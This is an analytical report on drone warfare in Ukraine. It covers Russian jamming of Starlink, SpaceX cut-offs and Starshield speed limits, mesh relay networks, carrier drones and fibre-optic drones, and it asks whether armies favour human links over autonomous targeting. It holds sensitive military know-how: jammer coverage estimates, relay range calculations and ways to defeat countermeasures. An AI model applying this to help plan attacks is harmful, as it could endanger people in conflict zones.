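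Russia tried to jam Starlink early in the war. In March 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said jamming had knocked out some terminals near the fighting for several hours at a time, and that a software update had got round it. Dave Tremper, then a Pentagon official responsible for electronic warfare, said in April that SpaceX had made the change within about a day. Neither explained what the update changed. The update reached terminals already in the field, whereas an army that has to replace its radios may wait months.

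### The Garant jammer

Russia's more serious attempt targets the satellites. In June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash who was advising Ukraine's defence ministry, described a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant, or "Wave Dome Guarantor". Terminals transmit to the satellites between 14 and 14.5 GHz, in eight channels of 62.5 MHz. Garant has a dish for each channel, and all eight transmit interference at the same satellite until it can't pick out the terminals in the area below. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s 1.5 Million Dollar Mobile Jammer Targeting Starlink Satellites* adds that the dishes travel on six trailers under egg-shaped covers and can run on generators or the local grid.

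According to Beskrestnov, one system disrupts an area of about 20 km² and costs $1.5 million. A circle of that size has a radius of about 2.5 km, so a drone flying at 150 km/h towards a target at the centre would spend about 60 seconds without a link.

Protecting a road takes many systems. The table shows the minimum number needed for 300 km of road if their coverage circles are placed edge to edge. The middle row uses the 25 km² area Beskrestnov gave in November, and the last row shows the number needed if he underestimated the radius by half.

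| Area per system | Radius | Time to the centre at 150 km/h | Systems for 300 km of road | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 km² | 2.5 km | 60 seconds | 60 | $90 million |
| 25 km² | 2.8 km | 68 seconds | 54 | $81 million |
| 80 km² | 5 km | 2 minutes | 30 | $45 million |

These numbers are minimums because the jammed zone has no depth where two circles touch, so a drone could hit a truck there without losing its link. If each system jams 20 km², keeping at least 1.5 km of jammed air on both sides of the road would take a system every 4 km, or 75 systems for about $112 million. At the thinnest points, a drone would still need only 36 seconds to cross the jammed air and reach the road.

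Losing the link for a minute matters much more against moving targets than fixed ones. A truck doing 60 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so a drone that flew on without target lock would miss it, while a fuel tank or a substation will still be where it was. Yet the Russians have the means to cover only fixed sites. Beskrestnov told the German broadcaster DW that Garant protects places such as a substation or a warehouse but is no solution for highways, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia is jamming Starlink. Will this hinder Ukraine?* To hit such a site, a drone has to hold its course for the last 2.5 km, which requires navigation but no choice of target.

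Most of the detail (the eight dishes, the area, the price and the count of systems found) comes from Beskrestnov, and his numbers vary between reports. The price is $1.5 million in most accounts but about $1 million in DW's. UNITED24 Media dates the first use, near Kharkiv, to 2024, while Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications* dates it to 2023. As an official adviser, he has reasons both to reassure his own side and to frighten it into hunting the jammers, so it's hard to guess whether he would understate or overstate the threat.

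Other people confirm the jamming. Four drone commanders and pilots of the 422nd Regiment told Reuters that Russia had put jammers near towns and military sites, some of which could disrupt Starlink (South China Morning Post, *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones*, 2026). The Ukrainian military has also released video of strikes on Garant trailers.

Soldiers disagree about how much the jamming hurts. One told DW that occasional Starlink failures had nothing to do with the Russians, who used the jammer mainly to calm themselves. Another, fighting in the Donetsk region, said that jamming had worsened the connection but that the army had lost no drones to it. A crew commander in the 422nd implied that jamming had affected his regiment's drones. By July the Ukrainians had found about ten jamming systems, and his regiment had taken part in strikes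 on two. "As soon as we struck that installation, our Starlink-equipped (drones) flew without problems," he says in The Insider's *Russian forces hide fuel in milk tankers and jam Starlink*. The accounts are compatible if most drones never come within a few kilometres of a Garant and jamming disrupts those that do.

Like any jammer, Garant reveals its position when it transmits. Ukrainian forces detect the transmissions, sometimes with help from NATO partners, and one system lasted only hours after they found it. A Garant costs $1.5 million, as much as 300 Hornets.

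In late August the Russian state news agency TASS reported that mass production had begun. Its source in the defence industry claimed that dozens of systems switched on together could temporarily bring down Starlink. The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026) quotes Withington, who said that $1.5 million was very expensive for covering twenty square kilometres and that "You just fly around the jammer." A drone can do that unless its target is beside the jammer. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, and the Ukrainian analyst Anton Zemlianyi were also sceptical of Russian claims, but they acknowledged that Garant had been effective on some parts of the front.

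UA.News' *Russians Are Increasing the Number of Electronic Warfare Systems* reports that, according to Beskrestnov in November, Russia had deployed such jammers at nearly all key targets in Crimea and increasingly along the front. They are also harder to spot because crews hide the dishes among parked lorries, split them between small car trailers, or put them under plastic sheeting that looks like a greenhouse. Ukraine still finds some, and Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*, reported another strike on 10 November.

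Channel 24's *Прикривають площу у 25 квадратів* reports that Russian companies have begun buying parts for another 300 to 400 jamming systems. If that is right, 400 systems covering 25 km² each could protect 10,000 km², a small part of the occupied territory. Placed along roads, however, they could cover more than 2,000 km, enough for the main supply routes. They would cost around $600 million. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia had warned in July that the drone campaign could become harder to sustain if Russia made more jammers.

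Even then, drone crews have several ways to respond. The drone expert Dmitry Sledyuk suggested to DW that drones could switch to a second communication channel inside a jammed area, take better routes, relay signals to one another, or navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. A person can still choose the target with any of these methods.

### Jamming a whole region

Nobody has tried to jam Starlink across a large territory for long, but researchers at Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology have simulated such an attempt. They estimated that China would need at least 935 high-powered airborne jammers, or 2,000 low-powered ones, to deny Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan. Stephens reports that the simulation covered twelve hours.

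Taiwan has an area of about 36,000 km², so each high-powered jammer would cover about 38 km² and each low-powered one 18 km². The second figure is close to Beskrestnov's 20 km² for a Garant, but that may be chance, since Garant transmits from the ground at satellites. The Chinese jammers would be in the air, presumably because a terminal's antenna faces upwards and the interference has to arrive from above.

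All 935 jammers would have to work at once. Aircraft and balloons have to come down for fuel or repairs, so a real fleet would be larger, and Taiwan's air defences would be shooting at it. Withington calls the job "Herculean". The researchers concluded that the jamming was possible in theory, and a state that builds drones by the hundred thousand might not consider 2,000 cheap jammers an absurd number. But the simulation does not support the idea that a capable enemy can easily block such a network over a battlefield.

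During protests in Iran, the government shut down the internet, and people used Starlink to reach the outside world. The government then disabled Starlink for periods in parts of the country, apparently by jamming GPS, which is easier than jamming the Starlink signal. A terminal needs GPS to find its position, so that it can point its beam at the right satellite, and to keep its clock in step with the network. Without a position and an accurate time, it has great difficulty connecting.

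Jamming navigation is usually separate from jamming communications, but here it disrupts both. The weakness is in a civilian terminal, though, and Withington says that military equipment would have other sources of position and time that are much harder to jam. Ukraine's satellite-controlled drones have kept flying over territory where GPS jamming is common, which suggests that their makers have at least partly solved the problem.

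GPS jamming can also hurt the side that uses it. Iran's security forces probably needed satellite navigation themselves. Russia had used GPS interference against Starlink in Ukraine, but risked disconnecting its own smuggled terminals nearby. That risk largely disappeared in February 2026, when SpaceX cut off the Russian terminals.

### When the provider cuts the service

SpaceX itself caused the largest interruptions to Starlink in this war. On 24 July 2025 the network failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported that service was down along the entire front. SpaceX blamed its internal software. Having thousands of satellites does not protect the network against such a fault, because they all depend on the same software.

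Russian troops lost Starlink because SpaceX deliberately cut them off. Russia never officially had the service, but its army bought terminals through third countries and came to depend on them, first for communications at the front and then for drones. David Kirichenko, writing for CEPA, a research centre in Washington, reports that Russian drones, often with Starlink connections, were hitting targets more than 200 km away. In late January 2026 SpaceX began to disconnect terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than a set limit, reported as between 75 and 90 km/h, which was low enough to prevent their use on most aircraft. On 5 February it cut off every terminal there that was not on a Ukrainian register, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*. Nearly all Ukrainian users had registered by then.

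The Russians tried to regain access by offering Ukrainians money to register terminals and, reportedly, by pressuring the families of prisoners of war to do it. Ukrainian hackers and the security service exploited the demand by setting up Telegram channels. They collected details of 2,420 Russian users, whose access they then blocked, and learned where many units were.

The best-known estimate of the damage is that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* states this as a finding in its summary but later attributes it to one Ukrainian commander quoted by The Independent. A commander may be able to judge this well, but he sees only one side of the front, and "effectiveness" could mean hits per sortie, the number of sorties or the depth of the attacks. The figure is best read as an experienced commander's guess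 that the effect was large but far from total.

Reports from individual sectors fit that reading. Anatolii Tkachenko, who commands a mortar battery near Huliaipole in the south, told Kirichenko that it was "much calmer" and that the Russians had been slowed for at least a month. Ihor Ivanov, on the Vovchansk front in the north-east, had seen no major change. The Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia could not keep up tactical strikes and ground operations at their earlier intensity, and Ukrainian troops counter-attacked in the south. In the same week, though, OSW recorded Russian advances near Sloviansk, in Kostiantynivka and around Shakhove.

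In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", because the army still had ordinary military radios and cables. She wrote less than three weeks after the cut-off and mostly about command. Losing the satellite link probably hurt long-range drone crews more than headquarters.

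Weapons that had never needed a live link were unaffected. Welsch counted an average of 181 Russian long-range drone launches a night in February, up from 143 in January. Most were Shahed-type drones, which usually fly to coordinates entered before launch. Ukraine shot down a larger share of the long-range drones than in January, but Welsch credits Ukraine's interceptor drones and other defences for that.

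The cut-off is close to an experiment on the argument from jamming, since an army lost a good link overnight. In the first weeks, the Russians looked for other links. By 9 February they were delivering terminals for their own Yamal and Express satellites to the front, and they also turned to mesh radios and fibre-optic drones. The Ukrainian commander thought they might have substitutes within one or two months but would need three to five years to match what they had lost. This early response shows that the army still had other options after losing a very good link. It doesn't show what Russia will do in the long run, because an army can't field target search in a fortnight.

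Gonets, a satellite system in development since the 1990s, is one of the poorest Russian substitutes for Starlink. It is so slow that it can carry only short text messages. Nobody could use it to fly a drone or to send the picture needed to decide on an attack, but it could in principle carry the approval to attack.

Ukraine was next to lose part of its service, in October 2026, when drones using Starshield began to lose their connection above about 160 km/h. Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*, citing the Associated Press, says the American side imposed the limit one morning without warning. The limit hurt air defence most. Russia had begun to send jet-powered Shaheds that can exceed 400 km/h, and Ukraine had recently worked out how to hit them with interceptors controlled through Starshield. Cook (2026) writes in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield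 limits* that other drones had to slow to about half their earlier speed, which leaves them exposed for longer.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, reports conflicting accounts from Musk, Kyiv and the White House of who ordered the limit. Musk said that decisions about Starshield belonged to the US government, while President Trump said that he had not ordered any restriction. On 19 October President Zelensky said that equipment was failing at speeds of 130 to 161 km/h, varying along the front, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns*.

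By 12 November, Zelensky was saying that the limits had been reimposed and that some Russian strikes had got through as a result (Deschide.md, *Zelenski*). That day's disruption came as American envoys were meeting President Putin (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). Zelensky said SpaceX denied any restrictions and cited a technical issue. Two soldiers told Cook that the October limit was still in force in mid-November.

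This episode is better evidence for autonomy than anything Garant has done. Zelensky claimed that the limits had idled 2,000 Bars interceptors. If so, those weapons were useless without their link, as the argument from jamming predicts. An interceptor that could find a jet-powered drone for itself would have kept working. Few targets are easier to tell apart from civilians than an attack drone flying at 400 km/h, although the interceptor might still hit friendly aircraft. But Kyiv first tried to restore the link, asking for an end to the limit or access to the aviation version of Starshield, which has no speed limit and costs considerably more. It was also considering Amazon's satellites and OneWeb, a network owned by the French company Eutelsat. Ukraine already uses OneWeb, but it can't yet replace Starshield for fast drones.

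Enemy jamming caused none of these problems. One remedy is for a country to have its own satellites, but few can afford them. Another is to use a second provider, which helps only if its terminals are light and fast enough for the drone.

### An attack on the satellites or ground stations

Russia has jammed Starlink but has not shot at its satellites. They belong to an American company, and destroying them would risk war with the United States. That restraint would be gone in a war between the United States and China, so Ukraine's experience would be a poor guide to how well Starlink would hold up.

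China and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, in 2007 and 2021 respectively, but destroying even a tenth of Starlink that way would take about a thousand missiles. The debris would also endanger the attacker's satellites. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable far more satellites at once, and American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Such a weapon would damage almost everyone's satellites, which has been a reason to doubt that anyone would use it. That reason gets stronger as other countries build their own networks. Inside GNSS lists three Chinese projects that each plan 10,000 to 15,000 satellites, and a Russian one, Rassvet, that aims for 292 by 2030 but had only 16 in orbit.

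Starlink's ground stations, where its traffic usually comes down, are easier to reach than its satellites, and missiles or saboteurs can hit them. Many of the satellites can pass data to one another by laser, so they can send traffic to a station farther away if one is lost, with some delay and less capacity. A cyberattack on the software that controls the network might do more damage. Hackers working for Russia disabled tens of thousands of terminals of another satellite company, Viasat, in the hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. SpaceX ended the Starlink outage of July 2025 in hours, but an attacker would try to cause a longer one and time it to suit its plans.

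An attack of this kind would most hurt a force whose weapons all relied on one network. Taiwan has arranged for two satellite services, OneWeb and SES, to back up its undersea cables. Analysts told Stephens that China could disrupt OneWeb around the island by jamming GPS on a large scale, while SES does not depend on GPS but has other weaknesses. "There's no single resilient service, there's only a resilient communication plan," said Crystal Tu of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research.

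## Relay drones, mesh networks and fibre-optic cable

An army that loses its satellite link can relay a radio signal in shorter hops closer to the ground, or run a cable to the weapon instead. Russia has relied heavily on both methods since it lost Starlink in February 2026.

### What a relay gains from height

Drone radios work at frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth cuts them off even over flat country. Over smooth ground, an antenna h metres up can reach a receiver at ground level out to the radio horizon, which is about

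distance in kilometres = 4.12 × √h

The radio horizon is about 15 per cent farther away than the visible horizon from the same height, because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. A 10-metre mast has a radio horizon of 13 km, and a relay drone at 3,000 metres has one of about 226 km. When both ends of the link are in the air, their horizons add up. An attack drone at 100 metres has a horizon of 41 km, so the relay could in principle reach it from 267 km away.

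A signal can be too weak to use even with a clear line of sight. At 226 km it is about 500 times weaker than at 10 km, so long links need strong transmitters or antennas that concentrate the power. A relay also helps with this, because it shortens each link.

In a city, buildings limit a relay's coverage more than the horizon does. A relay 3 km up and 30 km away is less than 6 degrees above the horizon, so a 30-metre building casts a radio shadow about 300 metres long. If the relay is only 3 km away across the ground, the shadow shrinks to 30 metres. The relay therefore has to fly almost over the target to keep a link down to street level, and air defences are often strongest there.

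### How a mesh finds another route

In a mesh network, every drone can act as a relay. Each radio tracks the neighbours whose signals it can receive and passes data to one with a working route to the operator. If that neighbour crashes or a jammer blocks its signal, the data goes through another. In the Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Michael Bohnert of RAND, an American research organisation, compares a plain chain of relays to a bucket brigade. A mesh is like three or four such lines side by side, with people passing buckets across as well as along.

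Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist who tracked the Garant jammer, says that a Russian mesh can keep relaying data even after Ukraine has destroyed 80 per cent of its drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech*. Whether it can depends on how many drones it started with. Suppose a link needs at least one surviving relay in each of three areas, and each drone has a one in five chance of surviving. The chain holds about 30 per cent of the time with five drones in each area and 71 per cent with ten, but ten per area takes 30 drones, each with an expensive modem.

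Each hop from one radio to the next also reduces the data rate. If the radios share one channel, neighbours can't transmit at the same time without interfering. A message that crosses three hops occupies the channel three times, so the chain carries about a third as much data as a single link could, and a short chain of n hops carries roughly 1/n as much. In a long chain the loss levels off, because radios at opposite ends are far enough apart to transmit at the same time without interfering.

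Euromaidan Press says the Russian network carries about 50 megabytes per second at best and 2 in poor conditions. The correct unit is probably megabits, since VietNamNet's *Trạm MESH Nga ẩn mình giữa lòng Kyiv* gives such modems a speed of between a few megabits and just over 70 megabits per second. If a single link carries 50 Mbit/s, about 17 remain after three hops, which is plenty for live video. If it carries 2 Mbit/s, 0.7 remain, and the operator can still steer but sees a coarse picture at best.

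Each hop also adds 7 to 10 milliseconds of delay, according to VietNamNet, which names no source for the figure. The video has to reach the pilot and the command has to travel back, so three hops would add 42 to 60 milliseconds to the pilot's reaction time. The XK-F358, a Chinese modem that Ukrainians have found in many Russian drones, supports up to 63 hops, according to Mark Hay, who runs the defence company Melrose Networks. That many hops would add about a second, in which a Shahed flies some 50 metres. Ukrainian officials say in DonanımHaber's *Rusya, mesh ağlarla Ukrayna’nın derinliklerine uzanan bir dron ağı kurdu* that the chains usually have two or three intermediate links, because more would make control less precise.

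### How Russia replaced Starlink

Starlink had let Russia fly cheap drones far beyond their usual reach. The Molniya, made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 km. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that Molniyas with Starlink terminals took part in attacks on traffic along the highway from Pokrovsk to Pavlohrad in January 2026. The institute says these attacks reached depths of up to 100 km, while Rubikon, the Russian drone unit responsible, claimed a little over 70 km.

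The first replacement for Starlink after the cut-off could not be used on a drone. UNN's *Occupiers urgently supply satellite Internet to the front to replace Starlink* explains that terminals for Russia's Yamal and Express satellites need a dish 60 to 120 cm across, pointed south or south-east with no cover over it. Troops can hide the dish farther back and connect it to the front by Wi-Fi, but it then serves a command post rather than a drone. Russian soldiers complained about the connection in conversations that Ukrainian intelligence intercepted, and the intelligence service said that the terminals couldn't carry steady video to command posts (Online.ua's *The Russian Army Found an "Alternative" to Starlink*).

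Russia also sped up work on its own low-orbit satellite network, Rassvet. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia is already using it for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). But *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* (Gutterman) reports that problems with the satellites and a lack of ground terminals could leave Russia waiting years for a real rival to Starlink. Both reports can be true, since a handful of satellites can serve a headquarters for part of the day without giving a drone pilot a continuous link.

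Mesh radio was the replacement that worked for drones, and Russia already had it. TechRadar's *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* traces the modems in Russian drones back to 2024. At first only the Gerbera carried them, a light foam drone that Russia used mainly as a decoy. Lrytas' *Ištyrė nukritusius rusų dronus* (2025) dates their appearance on Shaheds to July 2025. By October, Russian operators were using the modems to hunt trains, whose predictable speed and route make them easy targets for a clumsy drone. At the start of February 2026, just as Russia was losing Starlink, Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka and killed at least 12 people. Beskrestnov said that these drones also used a mesh network.

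The cut-off then led Russian forces to fit the modems to more types of drone. UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* reports that Molniyas received a smaller version with two 5-watt channels, along with an analogue video transmitter meant to draw Ukrainian jamming away from the real link.

In February a Ukrainian drone commander guessed that the Russians would take about six months to find an alternative to Starlink, but they found part of one in less than three. On 20 April drones attacked Beskrestnov's house near Kyiv, and he says some of them stayed at about 2,200 metres to relay signals to others flying low. From late summer, jet-powered drones flew over the capital almost constantly, looking for targets.

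### The strike on the Inkom business centre

On 29 September 2026 Russian forces released video of an attack on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. The drone had sent live pictures and responded to its operator's commands despite jammers throughout the city. Beskrestnov ruled out secret satellites and Russian agents on the ground as the explanation. He said a jet-powered Geran-5 (Geran is the Russian name for the Shahed family) hit the building while a second jet drone circled at almost 3,000 metres, relaying the signal and filming the attack.

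An example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates what the second drone contributed. Suppose every mesh radio transmits at 20 W, and a 10 W jammer on the ground is 1 km from the attacking drone and 3 km from the relay. If the nearest friendly radio were 100 km from the attacking drone, the jamming there would be 5,000 times (37 dB) stronger than the command signal. With a relay 3 km from the attacking drone, the jamming is only 4.5 times (6.5 dB) stronger, and an ordinary command stream gets through.

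The relay now has to receive commands from 100 km away with a jammer almost underneath it, and the jamming there is 27 dB stronger than the signal. A command stream of 50 kbit/s, spread over a 20 MHz band, fails. One of 2 kbit/s gets through, and the faster one might too if the relay's antenna received little from below. The video is easier to receive because it is sent away from the city, to a receiver as far from the jammer as from the relay. Bohnert describes the same trade-off in general terms, noting that a mesh built for distance is easier to jam, so one built to resist jamming has to keep its radios close together.

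Russia can start the relay chain near Kyiv by using ground stations in Belarus. The Belarusian border is roughly 100 km from the city, well inside the horizon of a drone at 3,000 metres, so a station there could reach a relay drone over the capital directly. President Zelensky said on 20 June that Ukraine knew of four such stations in the Gomel and Brest regions of Belarus. In September Ukraine's border service said the Belarusians were again helping Russia with this equipment, according to 24 Канал's *Из Беларуси в Киев*.

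Calibre Defence, a trade publication, estimates that a well-built relay chain keeps a drone under live control up to 150 to 175 km from the last ground station. Kyiv Independent calls this roughly twice the range that Beskrestnov reported in 2025. However, the Institute for the Study of War cites him as reporting that Gerans streamed video from as far as 200 km inside Ukraine, so the range may have grown by less than that. UNIAN's *Дістають на 175 км углиб тилу* reports that an operator steered a Geran into a gas condensate plant in the Poltava region, about 125 km from Russian-held territory, which is within Calibre Defence's estimate.

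The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone descends and buildings come between it and the relay. Another strike, on the headquarters of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, was accurate even though Beskrestnov saw no other Shahed in the air that could have relayed the signal. He suspects that Russia has hidden between one and three relays in Kyiv and switches them on briefly as a drone approaches. Hay agrees that this is technically possible, since a modem in a flat or on a roof could connect to the operator over the internet. The Russian pilot's commands would then travel over Ukraine's own broadband. In UNN's *"Flash": Russian repeaters may be operating in Kyiv to guide Shaheds*, Beskrestnov calls the hidden relays a theory that needs checking.

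Some of the Chinese radios cost more than $8,000 each, though Russia may pay less in bulk. Focus' *Нова партія обладнання для ударних дронів* reports that journalists from The Insider posed as Russian military suppliers and received an invoice for 500 modems at about $2.87 million, or $5,740 each. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* estimates that Russia launches about 5,000 Gerans a month, so fitting them all with modems at that price would cost about $29 million a month. Most don't need one, because preset coordinates are enough to hit a fixed target such as a power station.

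Ukraine can also attack the mesh itself. Beskrestnov says that his side looks for the modems' transmissions and jams them, and that electronic warfare can defeat the system. The Russians make this harder by switching some modems on only near the target and by changing frequencies. A relay circling at 3,000 metres is also a target, and shooting it down may cut the link to every drone beneath it.

### Carrier drones

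A carrier drone, or mothership, flies smaller attack drones close to the target and releases them. This saves the small drones' batteries for the attack, and the carrier can stay overhead as a relay. Russia used Molniya-2 carriers in 2025 to strike beyond its small drones' usual 25 km range. In February 2026 Beskrestnov reported the first Gerbera carrying an FPV drone. An officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade says in 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокні* that FPV drones normally work within 30 km but in isolated cases reach 50 to 60 km from a carrier.

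A carrier drone still needs a link back to its operator. According to Russian sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War, carrier drones that attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia used Ukrainian SIM cards. The mobile network then acts as the relay, and Ukraine can't switch it off without also cutting off mobile service for its own people.

Ukraine has pursued the same ideas with different machines. The volunteer group Wild Hornets built a large quadcopter, the Queen Hornet, that can carry a smaller FPV drone or relay its signal. The 92nd Assault Brigade has been developing a ground robot that launches attack drones on fibre-optic cable. Another ground robot, the Plushch, raises a 10-metre relay mast in 80 seconds and can be controlled from up to 10 km away, according to Euromaidan Press. Ukraine lacks a fast mesh network of its own for controlling drones at 300 to 400 km. China supplies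 Russia's modems, and Western ones are too expensive for Ukraine to use in large numbers.

Ukraine has already tried an alternative to these links for the longest distances. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, announced a carrier that could take two FPV drones up to 300 km and release them to find and hit targets with the help of AI. He was in effect claiming that the drones could search for targets themselves, or do something close to it, at a distance where Ukraine had no cheap radio link for a pilot.

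### How a drone flies on a cable

A fibre-optic drone trails a glass fibre thinner than fishing line. The fibre unwinds from a reel on the drone, so it can lie still on the ground instead of dragging along it. Light in the fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. They exchange no radio signals that an enemy could jam or use to find either of them.

The picture also stays sharp until impact. A cable works just as well close to the ground, behind a hill, inside a building or in a tunnel. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine's drone weakness*, Ukrainian drone pilot Davyd describes losing a shelter to a fibre-optic drone that manoeuvred its way inside. Some fibre-optic drones land beside a road and wait for a vehicle, which would be hard over a radio link with the antenna at ground level.

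A fibre-optic drone's range depends on the length of cable on its reel. Early models managed about 10 km. Soldiers have since recorded reels of up to 40 or 50 km, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, and Ukrainian officers have spoken of Russian drones that reach 65 km. A Ukrainian operator named Bohdan said in 2025 that flights of 10 to 20 km were typical and that some units had managed 32 km. On 25 February 2026 a fibre-optic FPV drone attacked the city of Kharkiv for the first time and hit a tree (24 Канал's *Вони дуже маленькі*).

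### The fighting in Kursk

Russia began using fibre-optic drones in the spring of 2024 and first used them in large numbers that August, after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. The troops depended on a single supply route, from Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. A fibre-optic drone works well against a route like this because its pilot knows in advance where the lorries will be and needs only enough fibre to reach the road.

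Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, says the drones helped make Ukraine's position in Kursk untenable over seven months, and Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did, a ratio he calls unprecedented. Many were supply trucks and troop carriers, though the drones also hit Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. A Ukrainian medic said drones watched every route until "our logistics just collapsed".

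It is uncertain how much of this the cable explains. Sutea finds that Kursk accounted for a disproportionate share of the fibre-optic strikes in Russian videos, but Russian bloggers chose which strikes to publish. The Russians also had glide bombs, North Korean troops and a willingness to take heavy losses. CEPA reported during the battle that Ukraine's general staff had counted nearly 40,000 Russian casualties in six months. A Russian governor claimed, without giving evidence, that the drones destroyed $300 million worth of NATO equipment. Still, Ukrainian vehicles in Kursk carried jammers, and soldiers who fought there complained specifically about drones that the jammers couldn't stop.

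### How many drones use cable

Front-line estimates of Russia's use of fibre-optic drones differ by sector. In October 2025 a Ukrainian platoon commander in the Kharkiv area told UNITED24 Media that they flew 20 to 30 per cent of Russian sorties there, and more than half in some other units' sectors. A spokeswoman for the 93rd Brigade, near Kostiantynivka, guessed half or slightly less. In May 2026 the Azov officer, whose battalion was fighting near Dobropillia, thought the Russians used radio-controlled drones more often than fibre-optic ones. He added that fibre-optic drones are hard to count, because Ukrainians mostly notice them after shooting them down or finding their cable.

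Ukraine's share is harder to establish. Its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded in 2025 that Russia led in the number of fibre-optic drones and their range of use. Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs within months of starting production in earnest, according to Sutea. At the end of 2025, a designer at the Russian company that makes the KVN drone said that Ukrainian numbers had multiplied and that many of the captured examples had reels of 20 to 25 km (Mail.ru's *В компании-разработчике КВН заявили об отсутствии у ВСУ успехов*). He was belittling Ukrainian technology at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate the quantity.

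Figures for drone production and fibre use are hard to reconcile. OBOZ.UA's *Россия наращивает производство дронов на оптоволокне* reports an analysis, based on a Russian manufacturer's word, that Russia was making more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month in September 2025. With 20 km of fibre on each reel, a year's output at that rate would use 12 million km. Soha's *Starlink rẻ hơn cáp quang điều khiển máy bay không người lái* puts Russia's fibre consumption in 2025 at nearly 60 million km, enough for about three million such drones. Ordinary telecoms, stockpiles or longer reels may explain some of the difference, but at least one figure is probably far off, so the soldiers' rough estimates remain the best guide.

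### What the cable costs

The reel adds weight. In CEPA's report from Kursk, Kirichenko found that fibre-optic drones had 10-inch propellers, compared with 7-inch propellers on ordinary ones. A longer cable also leaves less capacity for the warhead. The drones are slower, which makes them easier to hit with a shotgun. A soldier from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said that the drones performed very well but took too long to prepare.

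The cable can snag or break. To get its full range, Bohdan said, a pilot has to fly low and straight so that the fibre doesn't sag or catch on obstacles. Other drones can sever it as they cross, so most systems now carry a backup radio, but a drone that switches to radio can be jammed. Soldiers also cut cables with scissors. The platoon commander near Kharkiv had heard of teams that strung up tungsten wires and heated them to break any fibre that touched them, though he had not seen it done. Discarded cable winds round the wheels of vehicles on both sides.

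A cable can also lead the enemy to the pilot. One Ukrainian unit followed fibres back to a Russian drone base and struck it. Frost makes the lines glint in winter, but Bohdan thinks tracing one is nearly impossible where hundreds cross the same field.

Since early 2026 the largest problem has been supply. The price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to a Financial Times article summarised in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. Data centre builders want the same fibre, and China produces more than half of the world's output. The fibre for a drone with a 30 km range can now cost nearly $1,000, twice what Jajcay's team spent on a whole sortie. Russia buys centrally and in bulk, while Ukraine's manufacturers buy through hundreds of companies and middlemen.

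Because of the price of fibre-optic cable, some Ukrainian drone makers have gone back to radio or switched to Starlink, whose terminals cost about $300. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, had made the same calculation in March, when 35 km of fibre cost around $700 and a terminal a little over $400. At longer ranges, the cable's price now limits its use more than Russian countermeasures do.

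### Did armies choose links before autonomy?

Russia's main steps since 2024 do not look like a turn to weapons that choose their own targets. If jamming forced armies to field such weapons, they should have turned to them when their radios failed.

| Date | What Russia adopted | Problem it addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2024 | Fibre-optic drones | Ukrainian jamming of radio links |
| July 2025 | Mesh modems on Shaheds | Preset coordinates couldn't hit moving targets |
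| November 2025 | Starlink on Molniya drones | Short radio range and jamming |
| February 2026 | Yamal and Express terminals, more mesh modems | Loss of Starlink |
| September 2026 at the latest | Jet-powered relay drones over Kyiv | Distance and city-wide jamming |

Every step gave a human operator a new connection or repaired an old one. The Shahed is the strongest example because it had worked without any link since Russia first launched it. Russia could have kept it unlinked and added software to search for trains, but it mostly chose to spend thousands of dollars per drone to connect it to a pilot.

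Ukraine took a similar course. It copied the fibre-optic cable, then moved to satellites for longer attacks. When Starshield was limited in October 2026, Ukraine again tried to restore the link or replace it. Russian sources claim that Ukraine already uses a different satellite terminal, weighing 6 kg, for deep strikes. In *This is not Starlink* (Mukhina, 2026), Beskrestnov would neither confirm nor deny this claim.

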